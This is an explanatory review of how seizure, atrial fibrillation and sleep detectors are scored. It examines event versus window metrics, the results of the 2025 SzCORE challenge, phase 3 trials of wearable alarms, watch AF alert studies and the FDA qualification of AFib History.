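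Event scores can be higher or lower than window scores. Mohammadi and Zarei scored four detectors on up to three datasets each, and event F1 was higher than window F1 in seven of the eight combinations. *NeuroDETR* (2026) tests a newer detector on eight EEG datasets and reports the opposite, with average scores of 57.5% by window and 46.7% by event. Most of those datasets are for tasks other than seizure detection, such as imagined movement, so the matching rule may explain only part of the reversal.

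The 5-minute limit on event length stops a detector that fires continuously from doing well under any-overlap scoring. It splits a day of uninterrupted firing into 288 events, nearly all of them false alarms.

### Late detections

Detection delay is the time from the start of a seizure to the alarm. SzCORE's metrics do not include it, and an alarm 50 seconds after the end of a 5-minute seizure, or 350 seconds after its start, still counts as a hit. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts 5 minutes as status epilepticus. Mohammadi and Zarei added delay to the SzCORE scores because, they note, late treatment worsens the outcome.

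On unaltered recordings, three of the four detectors had median delays of 8 to 26 seconds. The fourth, EventNet, marked the start too early in 62% of the seizures it detected in TUSZ and 85% of those it detected in Siena. EventNet predicts the centre and duration of each seizure instead of labelling each moment, so the early starts probably reflect errors in its duration estimates more than any real ability to warn of a seizure.

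The researchers also altered the EEG slightly to provoke false alarms. One detector then marked the seizure's start too early in up to 96% of its hits, by a median of up to 3 minutes. Event F1 still counted these detections as hits, though they gave no information about when the seizure began.

These delays are based on where a detector marks the start of a seizure in a finished recording, and they can be much shorter than the wait for a real alarm. SeizureTransformer, one of the four, rescales each EEG channel using the whole recording before detecting seizures, so it could not run at the bedside in that form.

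The reference time is also uncertain, because experts mark the start of the same seizure at different times. For this reason, *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024), a systematic review, warns against an "arms race" for shorter detection delays. A difference of a few seconds in delay between two detectors may therefore mean little, but a difference of a minute would matter to a patient in convulsions.

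### The 2025 challenge

Developers usually choose the data on which they test their detectors. *SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a challenge in which they could not. Teams submitted trained algorithms, and the organisers ran them on private recordings from Filadelfia, a Danish epilepsy hospital. The recordings covered 65 patients, 4,360 hours and 398 seizures. Three specialists annotated them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Of 30 submissions from 19 teams, 28 ran successfully. The organisers ranked the algorithms by event F1, calculated for each patient and then averaged.

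The best F1 was 32%. The winner, SeizureTransformer, had an average sensitivity of 37% with 1.34 false alarms a day. STORM had a sensitivity of 99% but 290 false alarms a day, which is almost exactly how a detector that is always on would score, since a day has 288 five-minute pieces. Only one seizure went undetected by all 28 algorithms, but this is weak evidence that the others were easy to detect, because an algorithm that fires most of the day overlaps nearly every seizure.

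In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the top five algorithms found a single seizure, so each scored zero. The winner, which averaged 32% overall, must therefore have averaged about 42% on the other 50. It is more useful for a clinician to know that these detectors fail completely in nearly a quarter of patients, which the overall average hides.

The choice of threshold also affected the ranking. One team entered the same model, S4Seizure, at three thresholds. As sensitivity rose from 30% to 49% to 56%, false alarms rose from 2 to 7 to 13 a day. Which version is best depends on how a clinic weighs missed seizures against false alarms, but F1 uses a single fixed weighting. In the same report, HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank, with 60% sensitivity and 13 false alarms a day. SeizureTransformer ranked ninth, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

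An earlier version of the report gave the winner an F1 of 43%. The algorithm and the recordings were the same, so the change must come from the calculation. When an algorithm raises no alarm in a patient, its precision is 0 divided by 0, and the later version sets such undefined values to zero. If the earlier average left those patients out, it favoured algorithms that often raised no alarm. The changes in F1 fit this explanation. SeizUnet, with 4 false alarms a day, fell from 19% to 11%, and a detector with about one a day fell from 14% to 7%. DeepSOZ-HEM, with 14 false alarms a day, fell only from 31% to 30%, and EventNet, with 20 a day, stayed at 14%.

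Eleven points therefore seem to have depended on a convention that few readers would think to check. The earlier version also called the best algorithms competitive with commercial software, citing an F1 of 44.1% for the program Encevis on another dataset with somewhat more lenient scoring, but the revised winner scores 12 points below that.

A comparison with an older competition, Neureka, is no more reliable, because Neureka used different recordings and gave partial credit for partial overlap. Its winner had a sensitivity of 12.37% at 1.44 false alarms a day, and the organisers of the 2025 challenge see their winner's 37% at a similar false-alarm rate as a sign of progress. But an algorithm that found 37% of seizures and covered a third of each would score about 12% under a partial-credit rule like Neureka's.

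### New data or a new metric?

Nearly all the algorithms did much worse in the challenge than in their developers' own tests. STORM's developers had reported an F1 of 76% and ConvNet's had reported 80 to 90%, but both algorithms scored 2% in the challenge. Most of the evidence suggests that the drop came from the data rather than from event scoring exposing weaknesses that window scoring had hidden.

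Scoring the same outputs by event and by window isolates the effect of the metric. Dan and colleagues did this when they introduced SzCORE. A random forest tested on recordings from the CHB-MIT collection had an F1 of 53.9% by event and 21.7% by window. A transformer tested on the Temple University Hospital data had 63.2% and 61.6%. Mohammadi and Zarei also found higher F1 by event in most of their tests, with 62% by event and 46% by window for SeizureTransformer on TUSZ. Under these lenient event-scoring rules, switching from windows to events usually raises F1, so the switch alone cannot explain a collapse. Some developers may have used measures that produce even higher scores, so the metric could account for part of the gap in individual cases.

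To isolate the effect of the data, the challenge organisers kept the event scoring fixed and ran the open-source submissions on other datasets. They excluded each algorithm's results on data it had been trained on.

| Algorithm | Filadelfia (continuous hospital monitoring) | SeizeIT1 (continuous hospital monitoring) | Siena (selected recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet | 14% | 22% | 53% |
| zhu-transformer | 19% | 11% | 48% |
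| SeizUnet | 11% | 32% | 20% |
| SeizureTransformer | 32% | 36% | used in training |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 24% | used in training |

EventNet and zhu-transformer lost more than half their F1 when tested on continuous recordings instead of selected ones, under the same scoring. Model rankings also changed, with a rank correlation with Filadelfia of 0.82 for SeizeIT1 but only 0.54 for the Temple University Hospital data, which curators had built around events. A developer who picks the best model on the curated data may therefore pick the wrong one for a hospital.

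Even this does not show that the new signals were harder to read, because seizures were also rarer. The TUSZ evaluation recordings contain about 64 seizures per 24 hours, while Filadelfia has 2.2. Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on that rate. On TUSZ, SeizureTransformer had a sensitivity of 57% and 16.7 false alarms a day, which gave a precision of 69% and an F1 of 62%. If it kept the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate among patients with 2.2 seizures a day, it would detect 1.3 of them. The lower seizure rate alone would reduce precision to 7% and F1 by 50 points, to 12%.

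In the challenge itself, SeizureTransformer found a smaller share of seizures (37%) than on TUSZ but raised far fewer false alarms (1.34 a day), although the challenge figures are averages over patients and the TUSZ figures pool all seizures. Its F1 fell by 30 points, which doesn't show that false alarms became much rarer. Sensitivity and false alarms per day show both changes more clearly, and F1 is safest for comparing algorithms on the same recordings.

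Equipment problems can also degrade a detector without anyone noticing, because staff would notice only that there were fewer alarms. When Mohammadi and Zarei simulated strong noise from poor electrode contact, SeizureTransformer's sensitivity on TUSZ fell from 57% to 6%, and its false alarm rate fell by 96%.

Results since the challenge are better on public data. In Mohammadi and Zarei's tests of September 2026, EventNet led on TUSZ with an event F1 of 71% and 11.3 false alarms a day, but it reached only 46% on Siena. *NeuroDETR*, from October 2026, beats *DANCE* by 4.3 points in average event F1. *LookAroundNet* (2026), which describes a detector that also analyses the signal before and after the segment it labels, follows SzCORE and reports both scorings. The private Filadelfia recordings, which remain open to new submissions, are the better test of whether the gap has narrowed, because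 many of the original entrants already scored well on public collections.

### Alarms for convulsive seizures

False alarms have different consequences in hospital EEG software and home alarms. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, recent versions of commercial EEG software reach sensitivities of 84 to 93% with 1.7 to 5.5 false alarms per 24 hours. A false detection does little harm when a specialist reviews the recording afterwards. In one study of absence seizures (brief lapses of awareness), automatic marking cut the time to review a day's recording from 1–2 hours to 5–10 minutes. At home, each false alarm may wake a relative, and people who hear too many begin to ignore them.

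Home alarms also have an easier target, because most are designed to detect tonic-clonic seizures. In these seizures the body stiffens and then jerks, which gives a strong signal to a motion sensor on the wrist or a muscle sensor on the arm. They are also the most dangerous seizures. *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues, 2021), a guideline from the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE) and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN), cites a 67-fold higher risk of sudden unexpected death in people who have at least one such seizure a year and do not share a bedroom.

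The guideline sorts studies into five phases, from 0 to 4. Hubbard, Beniczky and Ryvlin (2021), in *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy*, explain that a phase 0 study can test an idea on existing data, while later phases check feasibility and compare the device with hospital video-EEG. Phase 3 has strict conditions:

- The study is prospective, involves several centres and records continuously with a dedicated device.
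- It includes at least 20 patients with seizures and at least 30 seizures.
- The algorithm and its threshold are fixed in advance and run in real time.
- Experts identify the true seizures from video or video-EEG.

Phase 4 studies follow patients who use the device at home. Many phase 2 studies instead analyse recordings afterwards and try several thresholds, which risks fitting the algorithm to the test data. Results can also differ widely between phase 2 studies. Smartwatches of the same brand detected 16 of 51 tonic-clonic seizures (31%) in one study and 12 of 13 (92%) in another.

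Of the 28 studies in the guideline, only three met the phase 3 conditions. All three concerned tonic-clonic seizures, with sensitivities of 90 to 96% and 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms per 24 hours. A wrist accelerometer detected 35 of 39 seizures and a muscle sensor 30 of 32. The 96% must therefore belong to the third device, an armband that measures movement and heart rate. But Hubbard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the guideline, list that armband at 81% for tonic-clonic seizures, which makes the top of the range less certain.

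These rates look far better than those of the EEG challenge, but precision can still be low. For someone who has one convulsive seizure a month, 90% sensitivity and 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms a day would mean 6 to 20 false alarms a month, and only 4 to 13% of alarms would be real. That may be acceptable when a missed seizure could be fatal. The false alarm rate also varies widely between users. In a home study of the wrist accelerometer in 71 people, the median was 0.1 false alarms a day but the mean was 1.4, so a minority must have had many.

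The detection delays in these studies also depend on when the seizure is considered to start. The muscle sensor took an average of 9 seconds. The accelerometer took 33 seconds from the start of the tonic-clonic seizure, but 55 seconds from the start of the focal seizure (one that begins in one part of the brain) that preceded it.

The guideline recommends validated devices for detecting tonic-clonic seizures, especially in people who are unsupervised but could get help quickly if an alarm sounded. It advises against using the devices then available for other seizure types. Both recommendations are weak, partly because nobody had established that the alarms improve patients' health. Four years later, Baumgartner and colleagues report that long-term use helps reduce injuries, but they still find no evidence that it prevents sudden death.

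### A phase 3 trial of a wearable ECG

Focal seizures without convulsions are harder to detect from outside the brain, but many of them change the heartbeat. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* (Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) tested, at two Danish hospitals, a chest patch that records the heart's electrical activity (electrocardiography, or ECG). A phone app measured how the intervals between heartbeats varied over the last 100 beats. It raised an alarm when the result exceeded a personal threshold of 105% of the patient's highest value during the first 24 hours.

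The trial used its own event rules. A detection counted as true from one minute before a seizure until one minute after it. After each detection, the app ignored further ones for 5 minutes. Without this pause, false alarms would have risen from 90 to 102. The researchers excluded seizures shorter than 20 seconds and treated seizures less than 30 minutes apart as a cluster. SzCORE would accept detections no more than 30 seconds before a seizure and would treat seizures 10 minutes apart as separate events, so its scores would not be directly comparable with the trial's.

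The device detected 38 of 42 seizures, a sensitivity of 90.5% (95% confidence interval 77.4 to 97.3%). It detected all 19 tonic-clonic seizures and 19 of 23 focal ones. The median delay was 28 seconds, and the longest was 278 seconds. False alarms averaged 2.5 a day. The median per patient was lower, at 1.1, because four patients accounted for 65 of the 90 false alarms.

The 90.5% sensitivity applies only to selected patients. Of 101 people in the test group, 36 had seizures, and 17 of those qualified because their heart rate rose by more than 50 beats per minute in their first recorded seizure. In the other 19, the algorithm detected 16.4% of 73 seizures. Across all 36 patients, it detected about 50 of 115 seizures, or 43%. The selection is medically reasonable, and an ordinary smartwatch could identify suitable patients, but a doctor cannot promise 90% sensitivity to someone whose heart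 rate has not yet been recorded during a seizure. The main result also comes from 17 patients, and the phase 3 standard requires at least 20. The study meets that minimum if all 36 patients with seizures are counted.

To deal with false alarms, the phone asked the patient to confirm or cancel each one and set a short arithmetic and memory task. Patients or carers completed this step for 62 of 73 alarms, correctly confirming 15 seizures and cancelling 47 false alarms. The paper describes the combination as 100% accurate for counting seizures, but that figure leaves out the 11 alarms without a response and the seizures that never triggered one. The app was also silent at night, when three of the four missed seizures occurred. The confirmation step could be very useful for a daytime seizure diary. As a safety alarm for someone who sleeps alone, the system would need a person to respond to night-time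 detections, which included an average of one false alarm every two nights.

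## Atrial fibrillation: alerts, diagnoses and time spent in arrhythmia

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an arrhythmia, or abnormal heart rhythm, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly and sometimes fast. AF can cause blood clots to form in the heart and travel to the brain, which makes it a leading cause of stroke. *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a review of 59 studies, estimates that 1–2% of the general population has AF and that 25–35% of patients have no symptoms. In paroxysmal AF, episodes come and go, each stopping within seven days, so a brief ECG in a clinic can easily miss them. Doctors conventionally diagnose AF when an episode lasts at least 30 seconds on an ECG.

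Many watches measure the pulse optically, using a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). The watch shines green light into the wrist and uses light detectors to pick up the small change in blood volume with each pulse. Software measures the time between pulses over a window of about a minute or more and classifies the window as regular or irregular. The pulse is irregular during AF, but occasional early beats and arm movements can produce a similar signal.

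### One classifier, three endpoints

A classifier that detects atrial fibrillation (AF) can trigger an alert, contribute to a diagnosis or estimate AF burden, the share of monitored time that a person spends in AF. AF burden helps doctors judge the risk of stroke and the effect of treatment.

Each endpoint needs its own test, because a detector that does well when scored by window can do much better or worse when scored by person. *Photoplethysmography based atrial fibrillation detection* lists a 2022 study by Nonoguchi and colleagues, who monitored 286 people with a wrist device and scored the results by window and by person.

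| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By interval | 86.9% | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| By patient | 98.0% | 90.6% | 69.4% |

The likely reason is that each patient contributed many intervals, and so many chances for both a hit and a false flag.

Sensitivity can also fall when a model that labels short windows is used to diagnose patients. In *Remote atrial fibrillation burden estimation using deep recurrent neural network*, Chocron, Oster and colleagues (2020) trained a network called ArNet to label windows of 60 heartbeats, using day-long ECG recordings from a database of 2,891 patients. On the test patients, its sensitivity was 90% per window, but only 66% when the team diagnosed each person from one randomly chosen window. Most AF windows come from people who are in AF nearly all day, whereas a random window from someone with brief episodes usually shows a normal rhythm.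 Flagging everyone whose estimated burden exceeded 4%, or about an hour a day, raised sensitivity to 85%, with a specificity of 98%.

### How three heart studies turned windows into alerts

Apple, Fitbit and Huawei have each run a very large study of AF alerts. Apple (2020) describes its alert rule in *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection*. The watch takes a reading every two to four hours, provided the wearer is still enough. After an irregular reading, it measures more often, at intervals of at least 15 minutes. If five out of six readings in a row are irregular within 48 hours, counting the first, the wearer receives an alert. Two regular readings reset the process. (Ding and colleagues, whose *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models* compares the three studies, give Apple's rule as five irregular readings in a row, which is slightly stricter.)

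*Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) reports the Fitbit study. The Fitbit software analysed five-minute windows, starting a new one every 2.5 minutes while the wearer was still, and required 11 irregular windows in a row. Ding and colleagues report that Huawei's devices took a measurement every ten minutes and sent an alert after more than ten AF readings within 24 hours.

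These alert rules determine which episodes a watch can detect. Fitbit requires eleven overlapping irregular windows, which together cover 30 minutes. Apple's five irregular readings span at least an hour, and Huawei's eleven span at least 100 minutes, though the readings may come from separate episodes. A 20-minute episode is well over the 30 seconds conventionally required for a diagnosis, but a Fitbit would miss it even with every window labelled correctly.

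In exchange, the rules suppress false alerts. If a regular heartbeat had a 1% chance of giving an irregular reading, independently each time, the chance of one such reading leading to an alert under Apple's rule would be about 5 in 100 million. During continuous AF, with a 90% chance of an irregular reading each time, the chance of one leading to an alert would be 92%. Real errors, however, are far from independent. Someone with frequent early beats can produce one irregular reading after another, and requiring repetition does little to prevent the resulting false alerts. The review *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that in Apple's study, 71% of irregular readings and 84% of alerts coincided with AF on an ECG, a much smaller improvement than the calculation predicts.

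Apple's analysis of 226 participants supports this explanation. Fifty-seven of them received an alert while wearing an ECG patch, and 45 of those 57 had AF at the time. Eleven of the other 12 had a different arrhythmia that Apple classed as clinically relevant. These 11 alerts were false positives for AF, but some may still have been worth a doctor's attention.

### What happened after an alert

| | Apple | Fitbit | Huawei |
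|---|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 419,297 | 455,699 | 187,912 |
| People who received an alert | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) | 424 (0.23%) |
| AF found at follow-up | 34% of 450 | 32.2% of 1,057 | 87% of 262 |
| AF present during a later alert | 84% (72 of 86) | 98.2% (221 of 225) | no comparable figure |

Apple and Fitbit posted ECG patches to people who had received an alert, and the patch found AF in only about a third of those who returned one. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because people in the Fitbit study put the patch on a median of 18.6 days after the alert, and AF may have come and gone by then. Apple's investigators gave the same explanation, according to Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019). Huawei's 87% comes from a different kind of follow-up, in which doctors confirmed cases by clinical evaluation,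 an ECG or a 24-hour recording, according to *Consumer-Led Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*.

The much higher figures in the last row come from people who received another alert while wearing the patch, so the ECG shows what the heart was doing at that moment. This is the right comparison for the precision of an alert, but everyone in this group had already had one alert. As Lubitz and colleagues point out, AF is more common in such a group, so a first alert in the general population is probably less reliable. They also left out 16 people whose ECGs the cardiologists could not interpret. If all 16 alerts had been false, precision would have been 92%.

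The false alert rate is also hard to apply to other people. Of the 717 Fitbit users whose patch report showed no AF, 11 (1.5%) had an alert during that week. If everyone in the study had the same risk every week, nearly a quarter would have received a false alert over the median 122 days of monitoring, but only 1.0% received any alert. People who have had one alert are evidently much more likely to have another, whether real or false. Specificity per person also means little without the length of monitoring, because each extra week is another chance for a false alert.

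### The 11.6% sensitivity figure

The patches went only to people who had received an alert, so they provide no evidence about AF in everyone else. Ding and colleagues tried to fill this gap for Apple's study with participants' own reports. In the survey at the end of the study, 404 of the 929 respondents who had received an alert reported a new AF diagnosis, as did 3,070 of the 293,015 who had not. They calculated sensitivity as

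404 / (404 + 3,070) = 11.6%

The figure supports the warning that the absence of an alert does not rule out AF, but it is a poor estimate of how often the watch misses AF. According to MedTech Dive, the investigators wrote that they had not designed the study to measure sensitivity.

The unalerted group is so large that even a small share of mistaken answers would change the result. Apple recruited people who said they had never had AF, yet Healio reports that 15% of those who answered a survey after an alert said they already had it when they enrolled. The 3,070 reports of a new diagnosis amount to 1.05% of the unalerted respondents, which is surprisingly high for a median of 117 days of monitoring, given that only 1–2% of the general population has AF at all. If 0.5% of the unalerted respondents had reported a new diagnosis by mistake, removing them would raise the estimate to 20%.

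About 43% of people with an alert answered the survey, compared with 70% of those without one. If the people who did not answer in each group had the same rate of atrial fibrillation as those who did, the sensitivity would be 18%.

The survey also does not show whether the AF occurred while the person was wearing the watch and sitting still, or whether it lasted long enough to trigger an alert. Other errors make 11.6% too high. The calculation omits unalerted people with undiagnosed AF, and people who received an alert were offered a doctor's appointment and an ECG patch, which made a diagnosis more likely.

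In the Fitbit study, the alerts' sensitivity depends heavily on how it is calculated. In the survey, 454 people with an alert and 2,363 without one reported a new diagnosis, which gives a sensitivity of 16%. Lubitz and colleagues found a sensitivity of 67.6% (230 of 340 people with AF) using ECG patches as the reference standard. The patches are a better reference standard than the survey, but the people who wore them were less representative. All of them had already had an alert, and among those with AF the longest episode lasted a median of seven hours, which a 30-minute rule can easily detect. In Apple's analysis of 226 people, the patch found AF in 94, of whom 45 to 57 (48–61%) received an alert that week.

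A later version of Apple's alert was tested more directly. Innolitics, a website that summarises filings to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a study in which people with and without a history of AF wore a watch and an ECG patch together for up to 13 days. The watch alerted 124 of 140 people with AF (88.6%) and gave no alert to 290 of 292 without it (99.3%). Everyone therefore had the reference standard, whether or not the watch alerted them.

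Precision in that study was 98%, but a third of the participants had AF. If 1% of wearers had AF, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 57%. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two false alerts. It would have been 72% with one false alert and 47% with three.

### A proposal for reporting

Ding and colleagues also object that the three studies did not report whether AF was found promptly and that the alert rules do not appear to have been optimised. Their reporting guideline starts with the people in the study, then asks researchers to name and justify each target scenario, such as exercise, sleep or sitting. The Fitbit results show why the scenarios matter. Participants wore the device for a median of 23 hours a day, but during the patch week only 8 hours a day were suitable for analysis, mostly during sleep. Among people with AF on the patch, 22%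 had it only while awake.

The aggregation strategy is the rule that combines windows into an hourly or daily result and decides when to send an alert. Ding and colleagues suggest comparing strategies by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity across all thresholds. This works only if every strategy uses the same unit of time. For someone who has AF for one hour every day, random guessing would score about 0.04 by the hour, because 1 hour in 24 contains AF, and a perfect 1 by the day, because every day does. Reporting missed episodes and false alerts per person per month would avoid the problem.

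The guideline's metrics include how accurately a model finds the onset and offset of each episode. An accurate onset could help a patient see whether alcohol or coffee triggers the arrhythmia. The two times also determine the episode's length, but they need separate checks because a detector that marks both 20 minutes late still gets the length exactly right. Window length limits how precise these times can be. In Chocron and colleagues' database, 71% of AF events lasted less than a minute, roughly the length of one of their windows.

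Burden can be derived from the onsets and offsets. The guideline adds an "artifact tolerance index", which measures how performance declines as more of the signal is corrupted, for example by movement. Ding and colleagues offer three ways to calculate it: the slope of the decline, the worst signal at which the model still meets a minimum standard, or the area under the whole curve. The slope should not be reported alone, because a model that performs equally badly on clean and noisy signals has a slope of zero and would appear perfectly tolerant. The guideline is a proposal, and it does not include a test on real data or recommend limits for the errors. Its main practical value is that it makes researchers state the alert rule and the conditions of use, which window scores leave out.

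### From window errors to an error in burden

For burden, simple algebra connects the window scores to the endpoint. Let B be the true share of time in AF, and suppose all windows have the same length. The classifier labels as AF a fraction of the true AF windows equal to its sensitivity, and a fraction of the other windows equal to 1 − specificity. On average, therefore,

estimated burden = sensitivity × B + (1 − specificity) × (1 − B)

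Subtracting B gives the expected error:

expected error = (1 − specificity)(1 − B) − (1 − sensitivity)B

The first term is normal rhythm that the classifier counts as AF, and the second is AF that it misses. Their relative size depends on B, so the same classifier can overestimate burden in one patient and underestimate it in another.

Two Apple features illustrate this. AFib History estimates weekly burden for people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Innolitics' *Atrial Fibrillation History Feature* reports a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 98.8% for its classifier. For the alert feature, Innolitics lists a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 99.6%. The table applies the formula to both, with errors in percentage points.

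| True burden | Error with the alert classifier | Error with the burden classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| 5% | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| 20% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| 40% | −5.6 | −2.2 |
| 100% | −14.5 | −7.4 |

The alert classifier rarely labels a normal rhythm as AF, which suits a feature that millions of healthy people might use. If it were used to measure burden, it would miss twice as much AF in someone who has it constantly. A single threshold is unlikely to be best for both alerts and burden measurement.

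The burden classifier's errors cancel at a burden of about 14%. A person with that burden who wore the watch all week would spend 23.5 hours in AF. The classifier would miss 1.7 of those hours and label 1.7 hours of normal rhythm as AF. The weekly total would be right, but the labels for about three and a half hours would be wrong, and anyone using them to look for triggers would be misled.

The formula also predicts how a treatment effect would appear in a trial:

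estimated change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

For the burden classifier the multiplier is 0.914, so a true fall of 20 percentage points would appear as 18.3, a modest loss that is the same at every starting burden. Percentage reductions are understated more in people with little AF. If a treatment cured someone whose burden was 1%, the estimate would fall from 2.1% to 1.2%, an apparent reduction of 43% instead of 100%. Low burdens are common. Among the Fitbit users with AF on the patch, the median was 7%, and a quarter were at or below about 2%.

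All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every patient, but they vary. ArNet's window sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99% would imply an error of at most 10 percentage points, even in someone with constant AF. Among the 66 test patients with AF, Chocron and colleagues found a median absolute error of 1.2 points, but a quarter of the patients had errors of at least 6.7 points, and the largest error was 98.8 points, in a patient whose arrhythmia the network missed almost entirely.

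A cardiologist reviewed the five worst cases. Four had a very regular form of atrial flutter, a related arrhythmia that the researchers had counted as AF, and the fifth had AF with a slow heartbeat. ArNet uses only the intervals between beats, which give little evidence of an arrhythmia when it is regular. As with a cough monitor's constant error, longer monitoring would not correct the estimate for such a patient. A report on burden therefore needs to give the spread of errors across patients and describe the worst cases.

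### The FDA's qualification of AFib History

In 2024 the FDA qualified AFib History as a tool for clinical trials of cardiac ablation devices, which treat AF by scarring small areas of heart tissue. It was the first digital health technology to qualify under the agency's Medical Device Development Tools programme, according to the FDA's announcement. Trial sponsors can use a qualified tool for its stated purpose without justifying how it collects data each time.

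FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes a study that tested the endpoint itself, comparing the watch's estimates of weekly atrial fibrillation burden with those from an ECG patch in 280 people. The watch's estimates averaged 0.67 percentage points higher than the patch's (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 1.38), with limits of agreement of −11.4 to 12.8 points. The two estimates were within 5 points of each other for 92.9% of people and within 10 points for 95.7%.

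Those limits do not describe a typical user well, because most people had much smaller errors and a few had very large ones. If the differences followed a normal curve with such wide limits, only about 59% of people would be within 5 points. The FDA's breakdown by burden shows another weakness. The last column gives the errors the formula predicts from the window scores.

| True weekly burden | People | Mean difference (points) | Difference predicted by the formula |
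|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 175 | +1.51 | +1.2 |
| 0–33% | 26 | +1.17 | +1.2 to −1.6 |
| 33–95% | 6 | +2.06 | −1.6 to −7.0 |
| Over 95% | 72 | −0.86 | −7.0 to −7.4 |

Almost nine in ten people had either no AF that week or AF nearly all the time. For them, the test mostly showed that the watch could distinguish no AF from near-constant AF. Only 32 people had a burden in between, where measuring burden adds most to a yes-or-no diagnosis. Only six of them had a burden between 33% and 95%, and the confidence interval for those six was −1.28 to 5.40.

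The formula works well for people without AF but badly for those with constant AF, whose average error was much smaller than predicted. The classifier would need a sensitivity of about 99% in that group to produce an error of −0.86. Most of its misses must therefore be in other people, unless the software also corrects the weekly total. Either way, the pooled window sensitivity would have predicted the error in burden poorly.

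The breakdown also covers only 279 of the 280 people. The published averages imply that the watch underestimated the missing person's AF burden by about 58 percentage points. Including this person reproduces the overall mean and widens the limits of agreement from roughly −9 and +11 to almost exactly the published values. If this reconstruction is right, the watch missed AF that filled more than half of one person's monitored week.

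Accuracy may also be worse in the patients for whom the FDA qualified the tool. In the 36 people who had already had an ablation, the mean difference was 1.68 points and the limits were −12.0 to 15.4. The upper limit exceeded the study's prespecified maximum of 15 points. The FDA suggests that the small number of patients could explain this, and the confidence interval for that limit is wide (11.1 to 19.1). But the agency also notes that heart rate may vary less after ablation, which could make AF harder for the watch to detect. This would matter more than a constant bias, which cancels out when two groups are compared, because a change in sensitivity after treatment could look like a change in AF.

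The FDA allows AFib History only as a secondary endpoint, so it cannot by itself establish that an ablation device is safe and effective. The main reason is that the feature does not identify atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia, another fast rhythm from the upper chambers. In ablation trials, the agency usually asks researchers to count any of these arrhythmias after the procedure as treatment failure. A patient whose AF had been replaced by constant flutter could therefore have a low AF burden on the watch and still need more treatment.

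The feature also gives no start times or episode lengths, can miss short episodes between readings, and measures nothing while the watch is charging. Its qualification does not establish how large a fall in burden would matter to patients, which the FDA leaves trial investigators to define and justify.

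## Sleep tracking: agreement by epoch and minutes per night

Like AF burden, most endpoints in sleep medicine are durations. The reference standard is polysomnography, a night-long recording of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, usually with breathing sensors and video. A technician divides the recording into 30-second epochs (960 in an eight-hour night) and labels each one as wake, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3).

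Polysomnography is expensive and usually requires a night in a laboratory, so researchers and clinicians would like to use watches and rings that people can wear at home for months. Most of these trackers measure movement and pulse instead of brain activity, which makes it hard to distinguish sleep from lying awake without moving. They usually merge N1 and N2 into "light sleep" and call N3 "deep sleep".

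### The endpoints of a night

Four endpoints come directly from the epoch labels:

- **Total sleep time** is the number of sleep epochs times half a minute.
- **Sleep onset latency** is the time awake between lights-off and the first epoch of sleep.
- **Wake after sleep onset** is the time awake after that first epoch.
- **Sleep efficiency** is total sleep time as a percentage of time in bed.

Someone who spends 480 minutes in bed, takes 30 minutes to fall asleep and is later awake for another 30 minutes has a total sleep time of 420 minutes and a sleep efficiency of 87.5%.

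The first three endpoints add up to the time in bed, so errors in them are linked. Latency is especially prone to error because it depends on a single epoch. Suppose a patient lies awake for an hour before falling asleep, and a tracker labels 119 of the 120 epochs correctly but labels the tenth as sleep. It will report a latency of 4.5 minutes instead of 60 and add the remaining 55 minutes to wake after sleep onset. Total sleep time will be wrong by only half a minute.

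### One detector, two nights

Most of the night is sleep, so class imbalance can also make sleep trackers look better than they are, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2021) warn in *Validation Framework for Sleep Stage Scoring in Wearable Sleep Trackers and Monitors*. The table shows how a detector that recognises 95% of sleep and 50% of wakefulness performs on two 480-minute nights.

| | Ordinary night | Bad night |
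|---|---|---|
| True sleep | 420 min | 300 min |
| True wakefulness | 60 min | 180 min |
| Sleep labelled as sleep | 399 min | 285 min |
| Wakefulness labelled as sleep | 30 min | 90 min |
| Total sleep time shown | 429 min | 375 min |
| Error in total sleep time | +9 min | +75 min |
| Accuracy | 89% | 78% |
| Accuracy of always answering "asleep" | 88% | 63% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.49 |

On the ordinary night, the detector is barely more accurate than one that labels every epoch as sleep, but its total sleep time is only 9 minutes out because the wakefulness it mistakes for sleep nearly cancels the sleep it mistakes for wakefulness. The bad night has three times as much wakefulness to miss and less sleep to mislabel. Accuracy falls by 11 percentage points, but the error in sleep time grows more than eightfold, so the person who slept for five hours sees a total of six and a quarter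 hours.

Cohen's kappa does not reveal the problem either. It corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their overall share of sleep labels but assigned them at random. It is lower on the bad night, so kappa rises slightly even though the endpoint is much worse.

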